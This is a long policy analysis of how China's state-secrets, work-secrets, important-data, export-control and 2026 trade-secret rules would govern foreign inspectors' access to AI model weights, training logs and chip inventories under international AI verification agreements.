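# Would China treat AI model weights, training logs and chip inventories as state secrets or important data?

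## What would AI inspectors ask to see, and which Chinese rules could protect it?

Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. Any such agreement would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. In China, verification would be subject to several separate legal regimes that restrict what information a company may show to foreigners. None of them contains a rule written for AI inspections.

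Inspectors would mainly want to see model weights, training logs and chip inventories. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A training log records which chips ran during a training run, for how long, on what data and with what intermediate results. Those results include checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through. A chip inventory lists the types, numbers and locations of the AI chips an operator holds.

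### What a verifier would learn from each item

Most proposals start with the chip inventory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on how operators use their chips. A verifier can use an inventory to work out the largest training run an operator could carry out in a given time. It also gives inspectors a baseline for detecting missing chips. Public research provides only part of such an inventory. The paper cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole.

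Checking an inventory takes little technology. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judges that governments could do this immediately if they had physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as deployable now, and points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check declared nuclear material as it moves through facilities. The drawback is that inspection takes labor, and people cannot watch every site all the time.

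An inventory shows what an operator could have done, but the verifier needs the training log to find out whether a particular run exceeded an agreed limit. Such agreements usually state the limit in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform during the run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did and the verifier confirms that it is accurate. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run.

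Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over 90 days, that comes to 21.6 million chip-hours, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the agreement caps a run at 10^25 FLOP, the center could perform about three times that much computation. If inspectors confirm logs for 20 million chip-hours of permitted work, the remaining 1.6 million could produce only 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the cap. But five such centers could exceed the cap by combining their unaccounted chip-hours in one distributed run, so inspectors need logs from all of them.

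Inspectors who measured electricity use would still need to ask for records. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a power reading fails to rule out. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they found a worst case of 116% of the machine's declared capacity. An operator who matched the energy use of the declared work could still hide at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% only under the most restrictive assumptions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work. To do that, the verifier would need the code, the data and usually a checkpoint.

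A verifier with access to the weights can test the finished model for dangerous capabilities and confirm that it is the same model the developer trained or deployed. Weights are a poor guide to the size of the training run because they show how large the model is but not how much data it processed.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that companies declare their weights, training and usage data, code, hardware utilization and ownership of large clusters. Verifiers would test the sensitive material using technology that lets them check it without reading it. In their view, records of ownership are less sensitive than records of use, because weights and algorithms are directly valuable to a competitor and a list of data centers is not. They concede that an adversary could use such a list to pick military targets, but respond that the United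 States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This ranking is based largely on commercial value, whereas several of the Chinese regimes are based on harm to the state, so a chip inventory may well rank higher under them.

### Five protective regimes

China's State Secrets Law (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法*, 2024) covers information that bears on national security and interests, that an authorized body has classified by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. The subjects it lists include the economy and science and technology. The national secrecy administration, alone or with central ministries, sets the scope of state secrets, and authorized bodies classify individual matters within it. Every organization and citizen has a duty to keep these secrets. Under the law's implementing regulation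 (State Council, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例*, 2024), a body must carry out a review and sign a confidentiality agreement before giving a foreigner a state secret, and must ensure that the recipient follows the secrecy rules.

**Work secrets** are matters that state bodies and units handling state secrets produce or obtain in their duties, and that are not state secrets but would do some harm if leaked. Each central state body defines their scope in its own field. Geopolitechs argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that the concept applies primarily to government staff. If so, it would affect a private AI developer mostly indirectly, for instance when the developer holds a ministry's papers. The State Secrets Law leaves the handling rules to separate measures, and neither it nor the implementing regulation sets out a procedure for showing work secrets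 to foreigners.

**Important data** is data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. **Core data** is the tier above, under the strictest control. Sector regulators draw up catalogues of important data following a March 2024 national standard (Cory, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*), and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates them. These rules bind private companies directly. Under the CAC's measures on data-export assessment, *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022), a company must apply for a state security assessment before providing important data abroad.

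**Export-restricted technology.** The Ministry of Commerce, with other ministries, maintains China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The catalogue covers only technologies; China controls exports of goods through separate lists. Exporters, private or public, need a license to export a restricted technology and may not export a prohibited one. A 2026 draft would revise the catalogue.

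**Commercial secrets**, known elsewhere as trade secrets, are valuable business or technical information that the owner keeps confidential. The owner decides who may see it. The market regulator and the courts act when someone takes or leaks it without permission.

| Regime | Who decides what it covers | Does it bind a private company? | What must happen before a foreigner receives the information? |
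|---|---|---|---|
| State secrets | Secrecy administration and central ministries set the scope (for military matters, the Central Military Commission); authorized bodies classify | Yes | Review, confidentiality agreement and supervision; separate approval to take a copy abroad |
| Work secrets | Central state bodies, each for its own field | Mostly at second hand; the main duty falls on state bodies and their staff | No procedure in the law or regulation; separate measures apply |
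| Important and core data | Sector regulators, with the Cyberspace Administration coordinating | Yes | State security assessment for important data; stricter control for core data |
| Export-restricted technology | Ministry of Commerce with other ministries | Yes | License if restricted; no export if prohibited |
| Commercial secrets | The owner, by keeping the information confidential; regulators and courts in a dispute | Yes, as to other companies' secrets; its own are its to share | Consent of the owner |

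The Chinese state itself faces few such barriers. According to Cory, the data laws require companies to classify, protect and localize data and to seek approval to move it, but place no comparable limits on the state's own access. Chinese officials could probably see most of what a verifier would want, but foreign inspectors would have more difficulty.

### Overlap between the regimes

Each regime has its own test and approving authority, and clearance under one does not count under another, so an inspector cannot assume that unclassified material is free to share. Model weights that no authorized body has classified as a state secret may still need an export license because the technique behind them is in the catalogue. The training log for the same model may contain important data, and the developer would then need a security assessment as well.

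The car industry already works under overlapping rules of this sort. In January 2026 eight Chinese ministries and agencies issued a joint guide on sending car data abroad. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *行稳致远*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, note that the guide links the reporting of important data, technology-export control and the rules on mapping. A carmaker has to consider all three when it exports data. These sources contain no equivalent guide for AI developers, and an inspection agreement would probably have to supply something like one.

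Chinese rules set an explicit order of precedence only between state secrets and commercial secrets. When commercial information is also a state secret, the State Secrets Law governs it.

### Reading a record in China and taking it abroad

An obvious compromise would keep the records in China and bring the inspectors to them. This helps under some regimes more than others.

For state secrets, taking material out of China is more serious than showing it to an inspector there. The State Secrets Law forbids anyone to mail or ship a document or device containing state secrets out of the country, and forbids carrying or transmitting one abroad without official approval. The implementing regulation bars carrying top-secret material abroad at all unless the state has provided otherwise. An inspector who reads a file in Beijing and leaves it there avoids those prohibitions. The rules on providing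 secrets to foreigners still apply, because they cover organizations that foreign parties have set up inside China. Giving secrets to a treaty body's Beijing office would therefore require the same review and confidentiality agreement as giving them to its headquarters.

For important data, there is almost no difference between letting an overseas party read it and exporting it. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问* (2022), a published interview on the measures for assessing data exports, an official explained that data stored in China counts as exported if overseas bodies or individuals can access it. The Ministry of Transport's *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）（征求意见稿）* (2025), a draft guide to car-data exports, lists the kinds of access involved: an overseas party querying, retrieving, downloading or exporting the data. Both texts seem to be written for remote access, and neither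 makes clear whether a foreign inspector reading a screen inside a Chinese data center would also count. The cautious assumption is that it would, because the wording depends on who accesses the data and not on where they are.

Technology-export law covers transfers from China to other countries. An inspector who studies a restricted training method on site and then flies home with that knowledge has arguably made such a transfer, even without taking a copy. A chip count is much less of a problem under this law because it doesn't reveal how to build anything. Location hardly matters for commercial secrets, because revealing one to any third party is a disclosure.

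### The commercial-secret rules of June 2026

The newest of these instruments is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), which took effect on June 1, 2026 and replaced provisions from 1995. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) points out that these are ministry-level rules, which rank below State Council regulations, although many commentators called them "regulations".

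The definition of technical information in Article 5 now lists data, algorithms, computer programs and code. To count as a trade secret, information must meet three conditions: the relevant people in the field do not generally know it and cannot easily obtain it, it has commercial value, and its owner has taken suitable measures to protect it, such as encryption, tiered access rights or confidentiality agreements. Some press coverage overstated the change, including Desmarais's Euronews report *New trade secret rules*, which said that any algorithm, dataset or program not publicly disclosed now counts as a trade secret.

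Unpublished weights behind access controls should easily qualify as trade secrets, but open weights do not, because anyone can download them. A company that modifies an open model and keeps the result to itself may have a new secret, because the rules protect new information made by improving on what is public. Training logs also look well covered. Under Article 7, interim results and failed experimental data can have commercial value, and checkpoints and records of abandoned runs fit that description rather well. A chip inventory could count as business information, which includes management and planning, as long as the operator has kept it confidential.

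Anyone who obtains a secret by improper means, or discloses it in breach of a duty of confidence, faces an order to stop and a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases. The secret's holder must file a civil suit to recover damages, according to China IP Law Update's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026). The rules also cover conduct abroad that disrupts the market and harms businesses in China, so an inspector who leaked a developer's code after returning home could in principle be liable.

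All of this protection depends on the owner's wishes. Infringement means acting against the owner's will, so there is no infringement if the owner agrees to show its weights to an inspector. The weights can also remain a commercial secret against everyone else if the owner shows them under a confidentiality agreement, which is one of the listed protective measures.

The other four regimes do not work this way, because they protect the interests of the state or the public. A company can apply for a security assessment of important data or for an export license, but it cannot approve its own application. For state secrets and work secrets, the company may not even be entitled to request permission.

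Even under commercial-secret law, a company can consent to the disclosure of only its own secrets. A cloud provider's logs may reveal what its customers trained and how, and the provider usually owes those customers confidentiality. An inspector who wanted the full log of a shared data center would need permission from every customer, or a law that made permission unnecessary. Under the 2026 rules, lawful disclosure to state organs to protect national security or the public interest is generally not infringement. This would let a Chinese agency collect the logs where the law provides for it, but the wording gives no clear basis for handing them to a foreign inspectorate.

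## How does information become a state secret, and could model weights qualify?

Under Article 2 of the State Secrets Law, information becomes a state secret only through an official decision, which a commercial secret doesn't require. The unreleased weights of a leading Chinese model could easily meet the law's other conditions, since they arguably bear on national interests and few people have access to them. Whether they are state secrets therefore depends mostly on who has the power to classify them and whether they have used it.

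Three texts set out the general procedure. The current law took effect in May 2024. NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, shows it beside the 2010 version in a chart, *Law on Guarding State Secrets*. The State Council's implementing regulation followed in September 2024. The national secrecy administration then issued classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), which replaced rules from 2014 and 2017.

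### From subject area to secrecy mark

Article 13 of the law lists seven subject areas:

- major decisions on state affairs
- national defense and the armed forces
- diplomacy, including secrets that China has promised other countries to keep
- economic and social development
- science and technology
- state security work and criminal investigations
- anything else the secrecy administration determines

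To qualify, information must also be capable of harming national security and interests if leaked. The list does little to narrow the category, because its entries cover "secret matters" without defining them, and the last isn't even limited to a particular field.

The central authorities do this narrowing in secrecy-scope catalogues, which list the specific matters in a field that officials must classify. Under the implementing regulation, each entry gives the matter's name, its secrecy level, how long it stays secret, who may know it and at which level of government such secrets arise. Officials circulate the catalogues only among those concerned, and under Article 8 of the 2025 rules a catalogue can itself be a state secret. An AI developer may therefore be unable to look up whether its weights are covered. No catalogue with an entry for model weights appears to be public.

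Each body with classification authority must use the catalogues to draw up a list of the secrets it produces. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) describes this duty as one of the highlights of the revised regulation.

China classifies state secrets at three levels. The English names below follow the translation in the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024).

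| Level | Harm expected from a leak | Longest period, unless other rules apply | Who may classify at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and those they authorize |
| Secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus city-level bodies and those they authorize |
| Confidential (秘密) | Some harm | 10 years | The same as for secret |

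Inside such a body, the staff member handling a matter proposes its secrecy level, its time limit and who may know it. The head of the body, or someone the head designates, approves the proposal, and the body keeps a written record of who decided and on what basis. The level must match the catalogue exactly. Article 17 of the regulation requires officials to complete these steps as soon as the secret arises.

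A body that lacks the authority to classify information must first protect it and then ask its superior to classify it. If it has no superior, it asks the department in charge of the field or the secrecy administration. It can also apply for its own authority if it regularly produces secrets, which the 2025 rules define as an average of at least six a year over the past three years. This authority normally lasts no more than five years, and the recipient cannot pass it on.

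Derivative classification does not require classification authority. An organization that carries out or handles another organization's classified matter must give its own output the same classification level if that output repeats, summarizes, compiles or elaborates on the original. One classified project can therefore lead to classified files at many institutions that have no authority to classify information themselves.

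Catalogues tend to lag behind technology. Article 25 of the implementing regulation covers matters that meet the law's test but appear in no catalogue. The body concerned sets a provisional level, protects the matter and reports it within ten working days. The national secrecy administration then has ten working days to decide the case if the proposed level is top secret or the body is a central one, and a provincial administration has the same time to decide any other case. Officials could therefore classify model weights in about four weeks even if no catalogue mentions them.

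Classified material carries a mark showing its classification level, a star and the time limit on its secrecy. For model weights stored on a disk, the mark would go on the casing. Officials may not mark anything unclassified this way. If marking classified material is impractical, they must send written notice to everyone entitled to know the secret.

Each body must review its secrets every year. Secrecy ends automatically when the time limit expires, unless the body has already extended it. Officials must declassify earlier if the catalogue changes or if publication would no longer do harm. Weights classified as secret in December 2026 could in theory stay secret until December 2046. A model that old would be only of historical interest, so officials who carry out the yearly review properly should declassify it much sooner.

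### Technology that officials may not classify

The Ministry of Science and Technology and the secrecy administration jointly issued additional rules for science and technology, *科学技术保密规定* (2015). These appear to still be in force, although they predate the current law. Article 9 requires classification if a leak could weaken defense or public security, reduce China's international competitiveness in science and technology, hold back long-term development, or damage the country's reputation, interests or foreign relations. A leading AI model almost certainly meets the competitiveness criterion, because anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without paying to train it.

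Article 11 limits this power. Officials may not classify technology that

- is already public in China or abroad
- is hard to keep within a limited group by any effective measure
- has no international competitiveness and no bearing on defense or public security
- is a traditional craft that has already spread or that depends on natural conditions

Article 29 of the 2025 rules contains a similar list for all fields. It bars officials from classifying matters that the public needs to know about, that the law requires them to publish, that are already lawfully public, or that they cannot keep within a limited group. It also excludes work secrets, commercial secrets and personal privacy.

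The exclusion of commercial secrets probably stops officials from classifying information merely because a company finds it valuable. They would still need a catalogue entry or a risk of harm to the state. The exclusion probably doesn't protect every private developer, even though unpublished weights are commercial secrets, because the State Secrets Law takes precedence where the two regimes overlap.

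### Published open weights

Once a developer has lawfully published a model's weights, no Chinese body has the power to classify them, and nobody can recall them. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. If American investigators cannot find all the copies, Chinese officials have no realistic way to limit who holds them.

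The protection covers only what the developer published. An open model's training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints may remain private, and officials could consider each of them separately. They could also separately consider a stronger version that the company keeps back, or a new model that someone makes by training the public one further.

If an employee unlawfully posted classified weights online, they would remain a state secret at first. The 2025 exclusion for public information covers only lawful publication, and Article 34 of the law requires network operators to stop transmitting leaked secrets and delete them on official demand. Article 21 of the 2015 provisions requires early declassification once the technology has spread and no remedy is available, which would be the case after enough people had downloaded the file. The employee would still face punishment for the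 leak.

### Unreleased weights of a private company

An official body has to decide that information is a state secret. A company such as Alibaba or ByteDance does not gain that authority just by developing AI, and its product is not a state secret just because a leak would hurt China. The rules were clearly written with state bodies in mind. Most of the law's duties fall on what Article 7 calls state organs and units involving state secrets, and Article 19 requires them to classify the secrets they produce.

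The 2015 provisions offer the clearest way for a private developer's weights to become a state secret. Article 15 applies to organizations and individuals who produce technology that needs classification. They must protect the technology, then apply to a superior body with the authority to classify it. A company with no such superior body applies to the department in charge of its field or, if there is none, to its province's science and technology department. For a developer in Hangzhou, that would be Zhejiang's department. If the technology or a product containing it needs approval before it can enter the market, the application goes instead to the central department that grants the approval.

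This leaves some doubt about who would decide for AI, because several central bodies could claim to be in charge of the field. The route is also circular, because the company has to recognize that its technology needs classification, perhaps from a catalogue it cannot read.

The rules don't clearly allow a ministry to classify a private company's own work against its will, but in practice this may matter little. The government could add frontier weights to the science and technology catalogue without telling the public, then invite the leading developers to apply, and few would feel free to refuse. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) describes similar talks, in which the authorities discussed new export limits and tougher penalties for AI technology theft with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Officials who see overseas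 access to these models as a national security matter would easily find the harm that classification requires.

But classifying the weights of a commercial product would be awkward. Article 31 of the law forbids storing or processing state secrets on unclassified information systems. It also forbids connecting classified systems to the internet without protective measures that meet official standards. A company that runs a chatbot for millions of users keeps its weights on many networked servers, and all of them would have to meet these rules. Under Article 45, staff in classified posts would need official approval to travel abroad. These restrictions would burden companies that the government wants to compete internationally.

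For these reasons, the unreleased weights of an ordinary commercial model are probably not state secrets at present. The government is more likely to classify a model that a company has not deployed, perhaps because its capabilities seem too dangerous. It would probably classify such a model as secret or confidential, because Article 10 of the 2015 provisions reserves top secret for technology whose leak would cause extremely serious harm.

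### Weights from a state laboratory or a secret project

A state laboratory works under a superior body, so there is less doubt about who decides on classification. If the laboratory has classification authority, it can classify its own weights up to its authorized level; otherwise it must apply to its superior. State ownership or funding alone does not make the results secret, and the same exclusions apply as for a company. The laboratory can publish an unclassified model after checking that the release contains no secrets.

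Secret projects are different because officials make the main decision before any training begins. Article 17 of the 2015 provisions calls for timely classification at several stages, including when a research program is drawn up, when a project is approved, and when reviewers assess or accept the results. The classifying body also has to identify the key points that need protection, which under Article 19 include the project's goals, technical route and process, along with key know-how, parameters and manufacturing processes. The Chinese word for parameters, 参数, is also the usual word for the parameters of an AI model. The drafters in 2015 were probably thinking of engineering values, but an official who wanted to classify weights could cite the existing wording.

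If the sponsoring ministry has made the model a protected point, the laboratory classifies the weights derivatively at the same level and needs no classification authority to do so. The same applies to a private contractor on the project, with which the ministry must sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Article 14 of the 2025 rules, the ministry could also give the contractor authority to classify specific matters that arise in the work.

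Article 29 bars derivative classification of output that does not summarize, compile or elaborate the content of the classified matter. Suppose a ministry classifies the intended use of a model, and the laboratory first trains a general language model on public text. Those weights would not obviously reveal the use, so the laboratory should arguably leave them unclassified. If it then trains the model on classified data, the weights may contain some of that data, and the case for secrecy is much stronger. Defense technology falls outside the 2015 provisions and follows separate rules.

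### Data that become secret in combination

Information can also become a state secret when it is combined with other information. Article 36 of the 2024 law, which has no counterpart in the 2010 version, requires the secrecy authorities to guard against leaks that arise when data are aggregated or linked. Organizations that handle state secrets must strengthen protection of any combined data that qualify as a state secret.

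Under the 2025 rules, combined data can qualify as a state secret. If a catalogue already covers the combination, the body applies the catalogue. If no catalogue covers it, but the data have reached "a certain precision or scale" and meet the law's tests of subject and harm, Article 35 requires the body to protect the data at once and report them to the central authority for the field, which decides whether they are secret. The rules give no figure for precision or scale, so nobody can calculate in advance when a dataset becomes secret.

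Model weights are an odd fit for this clause. Training calculates them from data but does not gather that data into one place where someone can look it up. The clause could apply if a model reproduced sensitive facts that were previously scattered across its training data. It fits a list much better. A complete national list of wells or data centers, with coordinates, would show a foreign military where they all are, even though any one of them may be visible from the road.

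The clause also weakens the exclusion for public information. Even if every entry in a database is lawfully public, the compiled database may not be, and officials could treat it as a separate matter that could cause harm of its own. The 2025 rules do not resolve the conflict between the clause and the exclusion.

### Xue Feng and classification after the fact

Practice can depart far from the prescribed order of events, as it did in the prosecution of Xue Feng, an American geologist born in China who worked for the US energy consultancy IHS. According to *Beijing Court Sentences American Geologist to Eight Years for State Secrets* (2010), an analysis by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), he allegedly helped IHS buy a commercial database in 2005 with the locations and reserves of 32,115 oil wells and prospecting sites. Chinese security officers detained him in November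 2007. In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison and fined him 200,000 yuan.

ABC13's *Chinese court sentences Houston-area geologist to 8 years* reports from the court's verdict that a Chinese company had originally prepared the database for sale to China National Petroleum Corporation, PetroChina's state-owned parent, and that IHS paid $228,500 for it. The verdict also covered documents on geological conditions at onshore wells. Xue argued that oil companies around the world publish such data. The court rejected the argument and relied on the secrecy administration, which had told it the information was classified as either secret or confidential.

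The timing of that classification is crucial. The best available account is that officials classified the database after Xue had bought it, but this rests on a single organization, the US-based human rights group Dui Hua Foundation (2010), which said so on the day of the sentence. Its representative Joshua Rosenzweig was more cautious in China Economic Review's *US geologist gets 8 years under state secrets law*, where he introduced the same point with "As I understand it". CECC repeats the claim but cites Dui Hua for it. None of these accounts dates the classification or names the body that made the decision.

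An official body may have formally classified the database at some point after 2005, or the secrecy administration may have judged it secret only when investigators asked. Article 53 of the current law expressly allows authorities handling a suspected leak to ask the national or a provincial secrecy administration to assess whether something is a state secret and at what level. The implementing regulation gives the administration 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more, not counting time spent consulting experts.

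An appraisal can legitimately confirm that a document was properly classified, or establish that an unmarked copy came from a classified original. But neither the law nor the regulation limits it to checking decisions officials made before the leak. The regulation requires appraisers to apply secrecy law and the catalogues, so they could conclude that an unmarked file fell within a catalogue entry the file's buyer had never seen. Such a finding is hard to reconcile with Article 2, which includes legal procedure in the definition of a state secret, and with the duty to classify a secret as soon as it arises.

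Xue's case predates the present rules. He bought the data under the original 1988 law, and even the 2010 revision took effect only after he was sentenced. The newer texts set stricter procedures but keep the appraisal mechanism. The ownership of the data also limits the comparison with AI. CECC notes that central state-owned companies must protect business information that falls within the scope of state secrets, and that some may have the power to classify it themselves. A private AI developer is further from the state than an oil company of this type, but a state-owned telecom operator that trained its own models would be in much the same position as the oil company.

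### How much the formal limits restrain officials

Many foreign lawyers and researchers think the law is so vague that almost anything could be classified. Ross (2024) argues in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the ambiguous definition gives the government discretion over enforcement. He particularly worries that Article 17 makes it harder to know what may be secret, because it lets higher authorities delegate classification power in special circumstances. CECC quotes the legal scholar Jerome Cohen, who found "no meaningful way" in Xue's case to tell ordinary commercial information from state secrets.

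CECC also describes how, in July 2009, the authorities accused four employees of the mining company Rio Tinto of stealing state secrets. A month later they reduced the charges to commercial bribery and infringing commercial secrets. Prosecutors evidently thought the same dealings could be treated as either state secrets offences or commercial crimes.

Parts of Ross's argument depend on a broad reading of the text. He reads the duties to set up secrecy offices and conduct yearly reviews as binding on every organization in China, but Article 7 limits them to state organs and units involving state secrets. His concern about delegation is also weaker now that the 2025 rules require a written grant naming the recipient, the matters covered and the duration. His main point about the definition still holds, because outsiders often cannot see the catalogues that would make it precise.

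Chinese officials present the revised law as a move toward precision. 蒙城县人民政府's *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024), a county government summary, relays their explanation that accurate classification protects security and timely declassification lets people use information. The texts partly support this. Article 4 of the 2025 rules tells officials to classify as little and as precisely as possible. Under Article 51, officials who classify something they shouldn't have are to be corrected and criticized, and they face disciplinary action if the consequences are serious.

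CBL Translations' *China's Expansive State Secret Laws Explained* reports that agencies often label documents haphazardly or copy the main text without the label. A recipient who had no warning may then face a penalty for disclosure. This weakens the guide's claim that the rules are very clear and easy for well-informed professionals to follow. The guide also notes that under the Anti-Espionage Law, stealing information related to national security can count as espionage even if the information is not a state secret, which provides a way around the limits on classification.

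The dispute depends largely on who can enforce the limits, and on that question the skeptics have the stronger case. Secrecy departments and superior bodies can order a correction, and Article 26 of the regulation lets an organ or unit object to a classification, but foreign buyers and defendants have no such right. According to a 2007 Human Rights in China report that CECC cites, courts cannot question an agency's classification in a criminal case. Officials may also fear a leak more than an unnecessary classification, because a leak can end a career, while an unnecessary classification seldom has consequences serious enough for anyone to investigate.

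The formal limits still help predict routine behavior. Officials who follow them will leave open weights alone and will need a specific decision before they can treat a private company's model as secret. But the limits offer much less protection to a foreign inspector who has already read a file when the authorities decide that it was sensitive. The inspector could reduce this risk by insisting on a ruling beforehand. Under Article 25 of the law, the national or a provincial secrecy administration decides unclear cases. Only a Chinese organ or unit can bring a case, so the host government would have to obtain the ruling. Even a favorable ruling might not last, because the secrecy administration can revise its catalogues at any time.

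## What are work secrets, and do they reach AI companies?

Even if a file is ruled not to be a state secret, a state body may still have to protect it as a work secret. Article 64 of the State Secrets Law requires "organs and units" to protect the work secrets they generate or obtain in performing their functions. A matter qualifies as a work secret if leaking it would have "certain adverse effects".

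Geopolitechs compares work secrets to Controlled Unclassified Information in the United States, which is unclassified government information that officials must still protect. Article 64 requires none of the formal steps for classifying a state secret, including marking the document, so an outsider may not be able to tell that a document is a work secret.

### The harm test and the missing rules

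An earlier draft of the article defined work secrets more narrowly. NPC Observer's comparison chart shows that under the draft, a matter qualified only if the body had designated it a work secret and its leak would hinder the body's normal work or harm national security or the public interest. Legislators dropped both requirements from the final text, which does not specify who or what the leak must affect. A matter might therefore qualify just because its leak would embarrass a ministry or cause a loss to a company that had given the ministry its data.

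The separate handling measures that the law calls for could narrow this again, but none appear to be public. When the law passed in February 2024, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that they would follow but gave no date. The secrecy administration's first decree of 2026, listed among new rules by the State Council of China, concerns the identification of state secrets. Henan province's *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), local secrecy rules in force since February 2026, repeats the test in Article 64 and requires officials to follow "relevant state provisions" without naming any. The central government may have circulated measures internally, as it does with many secrecy-scope catalogues.

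Until something is published, central state bodies have a lot of freedom to define work secrets in their own fields. The Cyberspace Administration of China could presumably treat the files that AI developers submit to it as work secrets.

### Use of the term before 2024

The term "work secrets" predates 2024. Geopolitechs traces it to the Civil Servant Law of 2005, which requires civil servants to keep both state secrets and work secrets confidential.

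Public institutions used the category of work secrets too. In 2012, a teachers' college in Guangdong issued secrecy rules (*广东技术师范学院保密工作管理规定*) that covered work secrets arising in teaching, research and management. The college also called them "internal matters" and barred anyone from spreading them without approval. A training log from a laboratory at such a college would fit that description, even if the research had no connection to national security.

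The 2023 revision of the Anti-Espionage Law requires every citizen and organization to protect any work secrets they know about anti-espionage work, whereas the 2014 version mentioned only state secrets. If state security officers told an AI developer about their investigation into a suspected theft of its weights, the developer would have to keep that information confidential.

### Whom the duty binds

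Geopolitechs reads Article 64 narrowly, as a rule for state bodies and their staff. It says the vague wording is a drafting technique that leaves room for later rules and does not give the government new power over business. It concedes that Article 64 created a more ambiguous area, and urges the drafters of the separate measures not to extend the duty to ordinary citizens and companies. In an article about the new law, reported by NBC Chicago, the head of the secrecy administration did not mention work secrets. This omission fits the narrow reading but is weak evidence for it.

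Law firms are more cautious. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* warns that multinational companies may come across protected information when they deal with state bodies or with companies that have access to state secrets. The firm sees a higher risk in data related to government agencies, state-owned enterprises and sensitive sectors. It advises clients to sort what they receive from such sources by sensitivity, store it in China where possible and follow Chinese requirements before giving information to foreign regulators. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* (2024) notes that the law doesn't clearly define work secrets. Companies already tend to review sensitive files inside China, partly because officials might later designate something a state secret. The firm expects companies to adjust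 these reviews somewhat for the new category but keep the same basic procedure.

The text mostly supports Geopolitechs on who owes the duty. Article 64 addresses only organs and units, while Article 5 of the same law imposes a duty of secrecy on every organization and citizen. Legislators can extend a work-secret duty to everyone when they want to, as they did in the Anti-Espionage Law. The penalties in Article 57 also support this reading. They cover twelve kinds of misconduct, all involving state secrets or classified equipment, and a thirteenth category for other breaches of the law. A ministry that failed to protect a work secret could fall under the thirteenth, but an ordinary company could not easily do so because Article 64 gives it no duty to breach.

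But "units" is broader than "government". It covers any unit involving state secrets, which under Article 41 can include businesses that do classified work, such as weapons research or building classified computer systems. A private AI developer with a classified contract is arguably a unit, and Article 64 would then bind it directly. The reference to "performing functions" probably narrows the rule's reach, because the phrase suits a public body better than a business. The rule might therefore cover the contract work but not the developer's consumer chatbot. A state-owned telecom operator would find it harder to separate its public functions from its commercial ones.

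The word "obtain" in the definition matters more for most AI companies. Morrison Foerster describes work secrets as information that the regulated bodies generate, which leaves out information they obtain. A ministry can also have a duty to protect information that a private company created and then handed over. The narrow reading is right that the regulated bodies must keep the secret, but a company's information can still become a work secret.

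### AI records in company and government files

No official or commentator seems to have applied Article 64 to AI filings, so the assessments below are inferences from its wording.

| Record | Holder | Likely to be a work secret? |
|---|---|---|
| A private developer's own training log | The developer | No, unless it comes from classified contract work |
| A copy of that log filed with a regulator | The regulator | Yes, if a leak would have some adverse effect |
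| A regulator's test results and internal comments on a model | The regulator | Probably |
| A regulator's unpublished letter about those results | The developer | Possibly, but the developer's duty to protect it is unclear |
| A ministry's unpublished table of computing capacity | The ministry | Probably |
| A chip total that the operator has published | Anyone | Hardly, because a leak would reveal nothing |

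A log filed with the regulator would meet the harm test fairly easily, because a leak could show competitors how the developer trains its models and might lead other companies to tell the regulator less in future. A security-assessment file is even more sensitive, since it may describe how testers got a model to produce dangerous output.

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou reports to a provincial department that it has 20,000 AI chips, and the department enters the number in a table. Article 64 would not stop the developer from telling a foreign inspector the same number, but an official who gives the inspector the number from the table may be disclosing a work secret. The article regulates what state bodies do with their information, and filing a report does not make the developer a state body. If officials had classified the number as a state secret, however, the developer would have to keep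 it secret too.

A leak of the whole table would reveal which sites the department knows about, which operators have failed to report and how far its figures differ from those the companies give out, facts that exist only in the government's file. A leak of a single row may do no harm, because the developer has already given that information to the inspector.

Inspectors would therefore do better to ask a company for its original records than to ask a regulator for copies, but they would lose a useful check. If they could see both sets of figures, they could easily catch a developer that reported 20,000 chips to the province and 12,000 to them. With only the company's records, they would have to count the chips themselves.

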